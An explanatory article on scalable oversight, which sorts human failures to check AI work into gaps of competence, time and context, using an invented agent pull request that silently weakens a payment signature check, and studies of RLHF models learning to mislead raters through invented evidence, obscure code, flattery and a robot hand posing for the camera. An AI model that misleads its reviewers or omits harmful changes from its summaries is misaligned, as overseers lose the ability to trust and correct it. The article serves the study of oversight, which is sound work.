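# Why people struggle to check AI outputs: limits of competence, volume and context

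## What does it take to check an AI output?

An AI output is anything a model produces, such as an answer, a summary, a program, or a record of the actions it took on someone's computer. Checking an output means reaching a verdict on it, for instance that it is correct, safe to use, or better than another output. During training, paid raters judge samples of the model's output, and the developer uses their preferences to train the model. Once the model is in use, the people who rely on it have to decide whether to accept its outputs. In both cases, the checker is the person who gives the verdict, and the ground truth is the correct verdict, which the checker may fail to reach.

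### Ratings that train a model

The usual way to turn ratings into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), who surveyed its weaknesses in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer starts from a base model, typically one that has learned to generate text from large amounts of web writing.
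2. The base model produces sample outputs and people rate them. With chatbots, a rater often sees two conversations and picks the better one.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings. It takes an output and returns a number, which estimates how well a rater would like it.
4. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, adjusts the first model until its outputs score highly with the reward model.
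5. The developer collects ratings on the new outputs and goes round again.

In the survey's notation, a rating is y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the person, x is the output and ε is random noise. Step 4 maximises the average of r̂(x) + λ, where r̂(x) is the reward model's score and λ is typically a penalty for drifting too far from the base model. That sum has no term for whether x is actually good. The ratings stand in for it, so a mistake that raters make repeatedly becomes part of the training target. Casper and colleagues point out that models trained this way can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this confidence can lead to better ratings.

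A reward model is needed because reinforcement learning requires far more verdicts than people can give. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which set out the approach, notes that a program may need weeks of continuous play to learn a single Atari game. No one could comment on every move. The reward model therefore learns from a limited number of human verdicts and produces a very large number of automatic ones.

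### Review of finished work

Researchers have measured the other kind of checking best in software. Programmers have long reviewed each other's work through pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reads before the project merges them. AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks, now submit pull requests too. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

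*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 33,000 pull requests by agents on GitHub, where many projects keep their code. About 4% concerned security, and human maintainers treated those more cautiously. Even so, *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents' security patches repeat a narrow set of weaknesses and that projects merge many of these patches, while reviewers reject other changes over minor issues. This is evidence that reviewers make bad decisions, but it doesn't show whether they lacked competence, time or context.

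In an invented example, a shop's payment system sometimes charges customers twice because it mistakes a late confirmation from the bank for a new payment. An AI agent is asked to fix this and submits a pull request of 600 changed lines. The fix works, but four of the lines weaken a security check. The system used to reject any confirmation that lacked the bank's digital signature, and it would now accept unsigned ones that arrive at one particular address. The agent's stated reason, in a comment beside the four lines, is that a separate program, the gateway, has already checked the signatures of everything sent there. That was true until last month, when another team switched the gateway off. With this change, anyone who finds the address can forge a confirmation and collect goods without paying. The agent's summary describes the double-charge fix but doesn't mention the change to the signature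 check. The automatic tests all pass because none of them sends an unsigned message.

The ground truth is that the reviewer should send this pull request back.

A reviewer who approves a flawed output makes one mistake with one consequence, possibly a serious one. When a rater makes an isolated mistake among thousands of ratings, it may have little effect on the reward model trained on them. But a blind spot that raters share carries over into the reward model, and from there into outputs that no rater sees.

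### Skill, time and information

A sound verdict needs a checker who has the skill to judge the output, the time to apply it, and the facts on which the answer turns. Checking can fail for want of any of these:

- Competence bottleneck: the checker could not judge the output correctly even with ample time and all relevant facts.
- Volume bottleneck: the checker could judge each output given enough time, but there are too many to give each that time.
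- Context bottleneck: the checker has the skill and the time but lacks facts about the particular case on which the right verdict depends.

Three reviewers could miss the problem in the payment fix for different reasons. A junior developer reads all 600 lines and knows that the gateway is gone, but has never learned what a signature protects against, so the four lines look like tidying. A security engineer would catch the problem in ten minutes, but she has thirty other pull requests to clear by evening, so she reads the summary, sees that the tests passed and approves. Her equally skilled colleague has a free afternoon and examines the four lines, but nobody told him that the gateway was switched off last month, so he finds the reasoning in the comment about it sound.

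Reviewers who lack the competence, time or context to check an output all leave the same record, an approval. To find out which was missing, someone has to supply each one and see whether the verdict changes.

The type of problem depends on both the checker and the output, so the same pull request can be a competence problem for one reviewer and a context problem for another. The types can also overlap. The colleague with the free afternoon could perhaps have found out about the gateway by asking around for a day, so his lack of context was also a lack of time. Casper and colleagues similarly observe that even when raters have all the information available, too little time or attention can leave them in effect unable to see part of it.

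### Why checking is often easier than producing

Both kinds of checking rely on the hope that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If they are right, people can train a model to do things they could not do themselves.

Sudoku is the standard example of a problem whose solution is easier to check than to find, and Wei lists it first among his examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Solving a hard grid means trying many candidates against the constraints. Checking a finished one means confirming that each of nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit from 1 to 9, which takes 27 short steps and no ingenuity. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to the effort of searching, since anyone who can check candidates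 can also produce a solution by proposing them until one passes.

Computer science has a formal version of the question. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. Most specialists believe that P and NP differ, though no one has proved it, and Leike and colleagues take this belief as support for their assumption. It supports the assumption only by analogy, because a person rating an essay is estimating, not checking exactly as one can with a sudoku. *Rubric Curriculum RL* concludes that choosing outputs by an approximate judgment raises their expected quality but does not guarantee that any of them is correct.

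Some AI outputs can't be verified by the time someone needs to rely on them. Suppose a model forecasts that a proposed treaty will keep a certain country from building nuclear weapons for 25 years. The model can write the forecast in minutes, but nobody can confirm it until the 25 years have passed. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyses expert judgments made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. An earlier text of the same research, *Long range subjective probability* (2016), mentions forecasts that nobody could settle before 2022 and a few that will stay open until 2097. A checker who needs a verdict this week can only weigh the argument for the forecast, which is much the same work as forecasting. Neither more skill nor a colleague's knowledge can settle the question, because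 the outcome hasn't happened yet.

Other tasks fall between these extremes and take about as much work to check as to do. Wei mentions adding two 900-digit numbers and writing some data-processing programs, where following another person's code takes as long as writing one's own. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Leike and colleagues concede that checking may not be easier than answering when the question is yes-or-no, because the answer alone gives the checker nothing to work with. They think checking is again the easier job once the user also asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

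Wei suggests that a layperson can quickly verify whether a site like Instagram works, though a team needs years to build it. For code, that holds only for what a user can see. In the payment example, anyone can confirm that the double charges have stopped by running the case that used to fail. It is harder to confirm that the change did no harm, because that claim covers every message anyone might ever send to the system, including messages an attacker designs. Writing good tests does some of this work in advance. Wei says that test cases with ample coverage make every later check quick, but they help only with the failures that somebody thought of.

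Two things make checking easier. If someone points out the four lines and explains the forged confirmation, a competent reviewer can confirm the flaw in minutes, though finding it unaided might have taken hours. A reviewer can also reject work for being hard to check and ask for a smaller change that leaves the security code alone. Neither helps if the flawed output looks fine and no one raises a doubt. RLHF makes this more likely than chance would because, as Casper and colleagues warn, it rewards a model for misleading its raters whenever they can be misled.

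### How researchers have framed the problem

Research on this problem is commonly called scalable oversight. It covers methods meant to keep supervision reliable as AI systems become more capable or produce more than people can check unaided. Capability and volume are separate problems, and over the years use of the term has shifted from one toward the other.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes mainly a volume bottleneck. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The designer wants the user to be happy with the result after looking it over for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training relies on signals that are easy to measure, such as visible dirt, and the robot may learn to hide dirt under the rug. The designer can get the right verdict, for instance by consulting a person, but can't do so often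 enough. One proposed remedy is to show the robot its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, and have it learn which easily measured signals predict that reward and when they stop predicting it. Context also plays a small part, because whether a stray phone is rubbish depends on whether somebody lost it, and somebody has to ask.

By 2018 the emphasis was moving away from cost, which Leike and colleagues do not list among the reasons why a user may be unable to evaluate an outcome. They write that the domain may be extremely technical, like machine code, or highly complex, like a folded protein, and that the effects may be delayed, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem.

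In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) completed the shift by using "scalable oversight" to mean supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The bottleneck in this sense is the supervisor's competence, and many later papers use the term this way. *Confirmation bias* (2025) refers to protocols by which a weaker system reliably supervises a stronger one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits Amodei and colleagues with raising the question of systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's, although their chapter on oversight was about how much human attention it requires.

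Bowman and colleagues' own experiment covers both a lack of expertise and a lack of time. Participants answered questions on two tasks with the help of an unreliable chatbot. One task used exam questions, many of which call for specialised knowledge that the participants were unlikely to have. The other used questions about short stories of some 5,000 words. Any college-educated reader of English should be able to answer these after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five. Using a time limit to stand in for a lack of ability is a reasonable experimental design, but a method's success on the reading task doesn't show that it can make up for missing expertise.

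Others kept the strands apart. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, derives scalable oversight from two challenges, the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what the systems do. Casper and colleagues come closest to the division into time, information and skill, with separate entries for each:

- People make simple mistakes through limited time, attention or care. This is wider than volume, since it also takes in boredom and the temptation to cut corners when the pay is per example.
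- Partial observability, the condition in which the checker sees only part of what happened, limits what a rating can be worth. In one experiment people rated flat images of a robotic hand that was learning to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself in the raters' line of sight to the object, which from their angle looked the same as moving toward it.
- On difficult tasks people judge badly even with perfect information and extended time.

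They class the first two problems as tractable and the last as fundamental. "Tractable" means that better practice within RLHF could address the problem, though not necessarily easily, and "fundamental" means that a full solution would need a method that is no longer RLHF.

There is still no agreed boundary for the subject, as BlueDot, which runs courses on AI alignment, notes in its introduction. BlueDot's own definition covers both training and deployment. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), supervision is difficult when an agent acts faster than a person can review, or outside the reviewer's expertise.

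Bodkin and colleagues think the amount of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand, and they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to such amounts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a reason to expect that solving the competence problem would not solve the volume problem. Even if new techniques let people determine whether any given action of a very powerful system was acceptable, applying them to every action would cost too much in training, and more so in deployment. The document therefore proposes cheaper AI judges for most of the work.

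## How can one tell whether skill, time or information is missing?

A team that discovers a bad approval can repeat the review with more of either skill, time or information, keeping the other two fixed, and see whether the verdict improves.

### Changing one thing at a time

Each bottleneck has its own test:

- Skill: give the same output, the same files and the same amount of time to someone with more expertise.
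- Time: let an equally skilled reviewer work from the same files for longer.
- Information: tell an equally skilled reviewer more facts about the case, without allowing more time.

Suppose three people have approved the flawed payment fix. The tests would come out roughly like this:

| Reviewer | With more time | With more information | With more skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with unlimited time and full access | Still approves | Still approves | Rejects |
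| Senior engineer with three minutes and full access | Rejects | Still approves | Still approves |
| Senior engineer with a day who sees only the changed lines | Still approves | Rejects | Still approves |

The three reviewers approve for much the same reasons as the junior developer, the busy security engineer and her uninformed colleague. The first two can open the announcement that the gateway is off, but the third can't. Nothing else on the screen contradicts the comment about the gateway, so spending more hours on the changed lines doesn't help that reviewer.

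The tests identify what is missing here because each reviewer lacks only one thing. Suppose another engineer has three minutes and also sees only the changed lines. With an extra hour, this engineer would read the comment and believe it. With the news about the gateway but no extra time, the engineer would still not reach the comment. Neither test alone reveals a shortage, although the engineer lacks both time and information. To catch such cases, a team also has to test combinations of skill, time and information, which makes eight conditions if each is either scarce or ample.

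The team also needs to know in advance which pull requests are flawed, for example by planting the flaws itself, and it should include some sound ones. Without sound ones, a reviewer who becomes suspicious and rejects everything will seem to have improved.

Radiology provides a real experiment of this kind. An opaque patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough, and the image can't show whether the patient coughs. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, the image with the patient's clinical history, the image with an AI model's predictions, and the image with both. They had no explicit time limit. In one version, each radiologist read the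 same patients' X-rays under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that memory would interfere less. A panel of five experienced chest specialists set the standard for scoring.

The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI predictions did not improve them on average, even though the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists had room to improve, and they did move their estimates toward the model's, but they gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading when both came from the same image. A negative result can therefore mean either that the reviewer already had enough of what the test supplied or that the reviewer couldn't use it in that form.

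A positive result can also mislead if the added information contains someone else's verdict. If told to look at the four lines, the hurried engineer would probably reject the pull request, but only because someone else had already found the problem. In *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of radiologists' written reasoning about chest X-rays, readings that cited the clinical context were right 29.4% of the time, against 24.9% for those that did not. But the benefit was largest for conditions that the referring doctor's note often names or strongly implies, so some of the gain may have come from reading the answer off the note. The comparison is also observational, since the radiologists chose when to cite the context.

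Psychologists have long used a similar distinction between tasks that Norman and Bobrow called resource-limited, where performance depends mainly on mental effort, and data-limited, where it depends mainly on how much information gets through. Knight, Zheng and colleagues (2026) apply this to hearing in *A Data‐Limit Account of Release From Masking During Speech‐on‐Speech Listening*. They asked 240 people to transcribe one of two voices speaking at once. Scores on memory and attention tests predicted performance least well when the voices overlapped most, because too little of the speech came through for ability to help. In an experiment they cite, other researchers inserted silent pauses into fast speech. The extra processing time helped people recall moderately distorted speech but not severely distorted speech, because too much information was missing.

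Knight and colleagues add that most real tasks lie between the two extremes. The same is probably true of checking, so measuring how much an extra hour or an extra document improves accuracy is more useful than asking which single thing is missing.

### Shlegeris's budget argument

Much of the writing on scalable oversight describes a checker who could never understand the output. Jan Leike gives a version of this in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, saying that AI progress lets models do harder tasks while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Leike expects RLHF to start failing once the models' tasks pass that level.

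Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks this picture leaves out the more central case. The argument of Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, can be set out in four premises:

1. AI systems will take many actions, and their developers probably need to check many of them.
2. People would eventually understand any particular one of these actions if they spent enough time on it.
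3. Since there are many actions, a project has to decide how much human labour to spend on each, and that amount will be nowhere near the whole project's budget.
4. The budget per action therefore determines how subtle a problem the checkers can catch.

Scalable oversight should therefore mainly reduce the resources needed to reach good verdicts. Shlegeris describes this as improving the best achievable trade-off between the quality of oversight and the resources it requires.

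Let c(x) be the human time needed for a correct verdict on output x, b the time available per output, and B the time the project could buy if it spent everything on a single check. Checkers can handle an output when c(x) is at most b. When c(x) is between b and B, the project could find the flaw but will normally miss it. Shlegeris grants that when c(x) exceeds B, "we can't afford to check this" and "we could never check this" are equivalent in practice. Suppose b is fifteen minutes and B is a million hours. Checkers will miss both a flaw that takes two weeks to find and one that takes two million hours, but checking methods that need less human time have a realistic chance of catching only the two-week flaw.

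The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Shlegeris supports it by saying that much of the risk comes from early transformative models that aren't much smarter than people, and that it seems implausible that such a model could do something dangerous that a project couldn't uncover by spending its entire budget. This is a judgment about future systems, and the post includes no measurements to support it. Some evidence suggests that time alone is often not enough. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. This doesn't refute the premise, because a project with a large budget could hire better checkers than the ones in the study.

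The three definitions concern a particular checker, whereas Shlegeris asks what a whole project could find out. The payment fix is a competence problem for the novice, but a company that also employs a security engineer has to decide whose time to use. Many competence bottlenecks become time problems in this way once someone can reassign the work. The ones that remain involve outputs that nobody within reach can judge.

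The first discussion under the post was about what it means to understand an action. One commenter imagined an AI solving a maze and couldn't see how anyone could understand a single left turn without considering the whole route. The reply gave an example similar to the payment fix: an agent writes code, runs tests and submits a pull request, and a person has to rate how good it is and whether it does harm, for instance by adding a vulnerability. The reviewer may need to understand parts of the existing code, the tests the agent added and the purpose of the change, and can also read the record of what the agent did. In the maze, it is probably enough to know where the route ends and what resources it used, because nobody cares about the individual turns and they are unlikely to have harmful side effects.

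The same commenter suggested restating the claim in terms of subproblems that a person understands. The reply was only partial agreement. A reviewer doesn't need to know the best solution, only how good the proposed one is. This makes premise 2 easier to satisfy, since an engineer can judge a payment fix without knowing the ideal fix. The commenter also pointed out that a person might judge one step while assuming that the AI had done a decent job on the steps beneath it. The reviewer has then understood the action only if that assumption is true, and the comment about the gateway is an example of a false assumption.

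Another commenter agreed with Shlegeris and linked to work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Some of that work covers cases where the only difficulty is the amount of checking required, while the rest covers arguments so tangled that they are hard to check for other reasons too.

Shlegeris separates two ways a budget can fall short. Throughput is too low when the checkers can't produce enough verdicts. Latency is too high when verdicts arrive so late that, for example, agents sit idle waiting for permission to act. Hiring more reviewers raises throughput, but it won't shorten a check that takes one person two days of consecutive steps.

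Another question in the post is whether developers should collect fewer, much more expensive ratings. If very capable models can learn from a few examples, each example could receive many more hours of attention. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested the trade-off by training language models on yes-or-no questions. They assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a less reliable one from a much smaller model costs $0.10. Buying only cheap labels worked best with budgets of $64 or less, and buying only correct ones worked best with $1,024 or more. With $256 to $512, a mixture worked best, with many cheap labels first and some correct ones afterwards.

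They also found weak evidence that larger models need fewer labels. On a set of exam questions, 256 correct labels were enough to bring out most of the knowledge in a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), while even 1,024 did not reliably do so for one with 8 billion. If that pattern holds for harder tasks, the volume of checking needed for training may fall as models grow. That wouldn't help the engineer with three minutes, because the number of pull requests awaiting review doesn't depend on how many labels a model needs. The experiment also doesn't separate lack of time from lack of skill, since its less reliable labels came from a weaker model and not from an expert in a hurry.

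### Do the categories run together?

One objection is that expertise is largely stored context. A senior engineer recognises a dangerous change partly because they have seen similar ones go wrong, and they may know a company's systems so well that their skill is hard to separate from their local knowledge. Someone could also explain to the novice in two sentences what a signature protects against, which is hardly longer than the news about the gateway.

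The two messages differ in who can write them. The team that switched off the gateway can announce it to everyone without seeing the pull request, and a skilled reviewer will recognise that the announcement matters. The novice needs someone who already understands the change to pick out the relevant lesson, and the next pull request will need a different one. A workable rule is to count something as context if it concerns the particular case and a competent reviewer could use it immediately, and as skill if it applies across many cases and takes training to use. Some cases remain borderline, such as an engineer's familiarity with one company's odd conventions.

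Given enough time, people can also gain the skill they lack. The novice in the payment example could become a security engineer in a few years. In *Managing Verification Debt*, a commentary on research done with AI, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) separate the time that evaluation takes from the expertise and attention it requires, and argue that shortages of the two reinforce each other. A claim that an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days, or be beyond the competence of a researcher from another field.

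"Ample time" needs a limit, such as the longest anyone could reasonably spend on one output. If that limit is a week, a novice who would need three years of study to check the output has a competence bottleneck, and one who would need an afternoon with a manual has a volume bottleneck. Where to set the limit is a practical choice, and changing it will reclassify some cases.

Casper and colleagues remark that too little time can leave a rater in effect unable to see part of the information, which raises a similar problem. The hurried engineer and the one who sees only the changed lines both decide without knowing that the gateway is off, so they look the same if one considers only what each took in. But the hurried engineer has access to the announcement and would find it with another hour, while the other engineer has no access to it. Sending the hurried engineer more documents could even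 make things worse, because there would be more to read.

Some remedies work for both. A short note at the top of the pull request that the change relies on the gateway, which is off, would help either engineer. But most remedies are more specific, so the categories are worth keeping apart. A competence bottleneck calls for a more skilled checker or help with the judgment itself, a volume bottleneck calls for fewer outputs or quicker checks, and a context bottleneck calls for a way to get the missing facts to the reviewer.

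Suppose the company learns about the forged confirmations, decides that its reviewers don't understand digital signatures, and sends them all on a security course. The course wouldn't help the engineer who saw only the changed lines, because that engineer already understood signatures well. Given the same lines and the same comment, the engineer would still not know that the gateway was off and would approve the change again.

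A remedy can also work as intended and still not keep up with volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. AI-assisted development triples the number of applications, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. If the agency used to approve 20 harmful applications out of 1,000, it now approves 30 out of 3,000. Harmful approvals have risen by half because the agency made its reviews more accurate but did not address the volume.

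### When no expert has the answer

All three tests work only if a correct verdict exists. Sometimes people disagree because they want different things, and more skill, time or information will not settle the disagreement.

The model that Agarwal and colleagues use for radiologists separates beliefs from values. Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease, F how bad a false alarm is, and M how bad a missed case is. The radiologist recommends follow-up when p/(1 − p) is greater than F/M. Suppose two radiologists both put p at 30%, which makes the left side about 0.43. One thinks a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so their threshold is 0.1 and they recommend follow-up. The other thinks the two are equally bad, so their threshold is 1 and they don't. Their recommendations differ even though they agree about the X-ray. A later test might show whether the patient had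 the disease, but it couldn't show how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

Ratings for RLHF mix disagreement over values with ordinary mistakes. Casper and colleagues report that agreement among raters, and between raters and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77% in three well-known projects, but those figures don't show how much of the disagreement came from values. A developer could find out more by giving raters ample time, the relevant facts and expert advice, then measuring how much disagreement remained. Casper and colleagues also cite a study that found distinct clusters of human feedback. Differing values or shared misconceptions could produce such clusters, but random mistakes wouldn't.

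The usual training method does not distinguish raters' mistakes from real differences in their preferences. It treats all disagreement between raters as noise, so in effect it follows the majority, which may disadvantage under-represented groups. Better-qualified raters would make fewer mistakes, but someone would still have to decide whose preferences count.

### Outputs that mislead the checker

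The tests also assume that the output stays the same while the checker's resources change. This is doubtful for models trained with RLHF, which can reward them for misleading raters. Casper and colleagues mention false confidence and flattery of the rater's views as examples.

Misleading outputs make every bottleneck worse. A fluent but false explanation can persuade a novice who would otherwise have asked for help. A flaw spread over 600 lines takes longer to find than one in a short change. Saying something false about the gateway is worse than saying nothing, because a reviewer who might have asked about it now sees no need to. The comment in the payment example was only out of date, but a deliberate lie would have had the same effect on the engineer who saw only the changed lines.

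This also challenges Shlegeris's argument. If raters catch only the flaws they can find in fifteen minutes, training discourages those flaws and leaves the ones that take longer to find. The effort needed to reach a correct verdict, c(x), can then rise through training even if the task itself gets no harder. A team that tests its reviewers with obvious planted flaws will therefore overestimate how well they would catch the hard-to-see flaws that training has selected for.

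## How well do people judge work beyond their expertise?

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows how well people do outside their own field. Specialists wrote the graduate-level questions and tried to make them "Google-proof", meaning that a web search wouldn't be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the scores. Experts who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were studying for one, got 65% right, or 74% excluding questions where they later recognised a mistake. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they spent over 30 minutes on average and could use the whole web. Guessing among the four options would score 25%.

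If people guess at random whenever they don't know an answer, a score of s means they knew (s − 0.25)/0.75 of the answers. By this estimate, the experts knew 53% and the outsiders 12%. The estimate is rough, because a plausible wrong option can make people score lower than they would by guessing, but it suggests how little half an hour of searching helped the outsiders.

GPQA tests answering rather than checking. Leike and colleagues think that checking is easier than answering once the AI explains its answer, but a non-expert may not be able to tell a good explanation from a bad one. In a *Confirmation bias* experiment, people without specialist knowledge read long answers by GPT-4 and then researched its claims online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, yet they became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept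 a machine's output without enough scrutiny, may partly explain this.

Some specialised subjects are much easier for outsiders. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) tested people with no public-health training on questions about UK government health guidance. They could use search engines but no AI tools, and the researchers encouraged them to spend at most two minutes per question. They still got 88% of 600 questions right, against an estimated ceiling of 97%. The answers are in published documents, so finding the right page is usually enough, whereas a GPQA question takes several steps of scientific reasoning that an outsider may be unable to do even with the right page.

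Gaps between experts and non-experts, like the one in GPQA, also make sandwiching experiments possible. In these, non-experts work with a model to try to reach the same conclusions as experts, whose answers are used only for scoring. Bowman and colleagues chose their tasks because careful participants do badly on them without help.

### How often experts disagree

Experts often disagree with each other, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard for measuring non-experts' judgment. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test built from real work tasks in 44 occupations, professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupation without knowing which came from a person and which from an AI model. Two experts gave the same verdict 71% of the time. They weighed layout and style as well as correctness, so some of the disagreement was probably about taste.

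*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models plan operations, reports a kappa of 0.42 among its four experts. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance: κ = (p − q)/(1 − q), where p is how often raters agree and q is how often they would agree by luck. Perfect agreement gives 1 and luck alone gives 0. If the experts would agree by luck half the time, a kappa of 0.42 means they gave the same verdict in 71% of cases. They split two against two on 26 of the 190 items, which left no majority verdict to score anyone against.

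Evaluators tend to agree more when the question is narrower. In *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions that European executives face, the correlation between two evaluators was 0.29 for rubric scores and 0.52 for a checklist. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a similar difference among experts who appraised research on microbes as a cause of cancer. They disagreed completely on 7.7% of multiple-choice items and 19.8% of items that asked for a rating on a scale. Complete disagreement on the scales was most common for summary judgments, such as how reliable a paper was overall.

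Agreement was closest in *FrontierFinance* (2026), where graders applied a structured rubric to financial work. Their scores correlated at 0.986 with one another and at 0.965 with the lead expert's. They rarely disagreed about whether a number was correct, but disagreed more often about whether the work was easy to verify and maintain. This agreement doesn't prove that they were right, because graders using the same rubric can all miss problems it doesn't cover.

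Experts' ratings can differ by more than the effect researchers are trying to measure. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a small exploratory study, two experts rated AI analyses of lung-cancer data. Their ratings of the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference in quality between the two kinds of AI system being compared.

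Reference answers can be wrong too. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, audited FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, and corrected errors in 42% of its problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The models' scores then rose, which suggests the old version had marked some correct solutions as wrong.

### Training on what persuades the rater

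Most ratings for training come from people with less expertise and time than these graders. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training on such ratings affects a model's errors.

The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle, which counted as correct only if it passed every official test (34 on average). For each task, people judged a small model's outputs on 250 questions, before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. Thirty-five native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the story answers. They had access to the story and three minutes per answer. Ten computing or electronics students, all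 experienced in Python, judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Participants were paid more for correct judgments.

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their outputs more often and made more mistakes when judging them. The story task has two rows because Wen and colleagues trained with two reward models, one built for that task and one from general preferences between chatbots.

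| Task | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than a coin toss. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a different mix of questions doesn't explain the rise. The raters didn't put in less effort either. They used their full three minutes on the stories both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

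The raters' comments suggest why they missed errors. The story model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. Before, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, the invented quotations and statistics were more convincing, and the argument stuck to one side. The programs also became harder to read, so raters stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their own tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clearer structure made the fault easy to find.

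Some arithmetic shows why training on approval can do this. Let c be the share of a model's outputs that are correct, t the share of correct outputs that raters accept, and f the share of wrong outputs that they accept. The approval rate is

A = c·t + (1 − c)·f.

Suppose half the outputs are correct, and raters accept 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They therefore approve 60% of all outputs. If the model improves until three quarters of its outputs are correct, approval rises to 70%. If instead the model gets no better at the task but makes its wrong outputs convincing enough that raters accept 60% of them, approval also rises to 70%. Training on approval rewards both changes equally, so it will tend to produce whichever is easier for the model to learn.

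Under this formula, raising c by one percentage point raises approval by t − f of a point. With expert raters, t is high and f is low, so a model gains approval by being correct. Raters who can't judge the subject accept right and wrong outputs at nearly the same rate, so t − f is close to zero and the model gains almost no approval by being correct.

Wen and colleagues checked this explanation by training models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and false acceptances increased much less than under the flawed rewards.

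A related problem has appeared in commercial products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of rating data from the AI developer Anthropic, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

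### Was the experiment a fair test?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think faults in the set-up account for much of what Wen and colleagues found. The training code cut the stories so short that, in an estimated 86 to 88% of cases, they no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, not the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and persuasion was the main way left to get a higher reward.

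Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings, the story task with the general reward model. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer base model and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. Much of the gain came from the full stories. When the newer model was given stories cut as before, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the part with human raters, so it isn't known whether the retrained model's remaining errors would have been easier or harder to catch.

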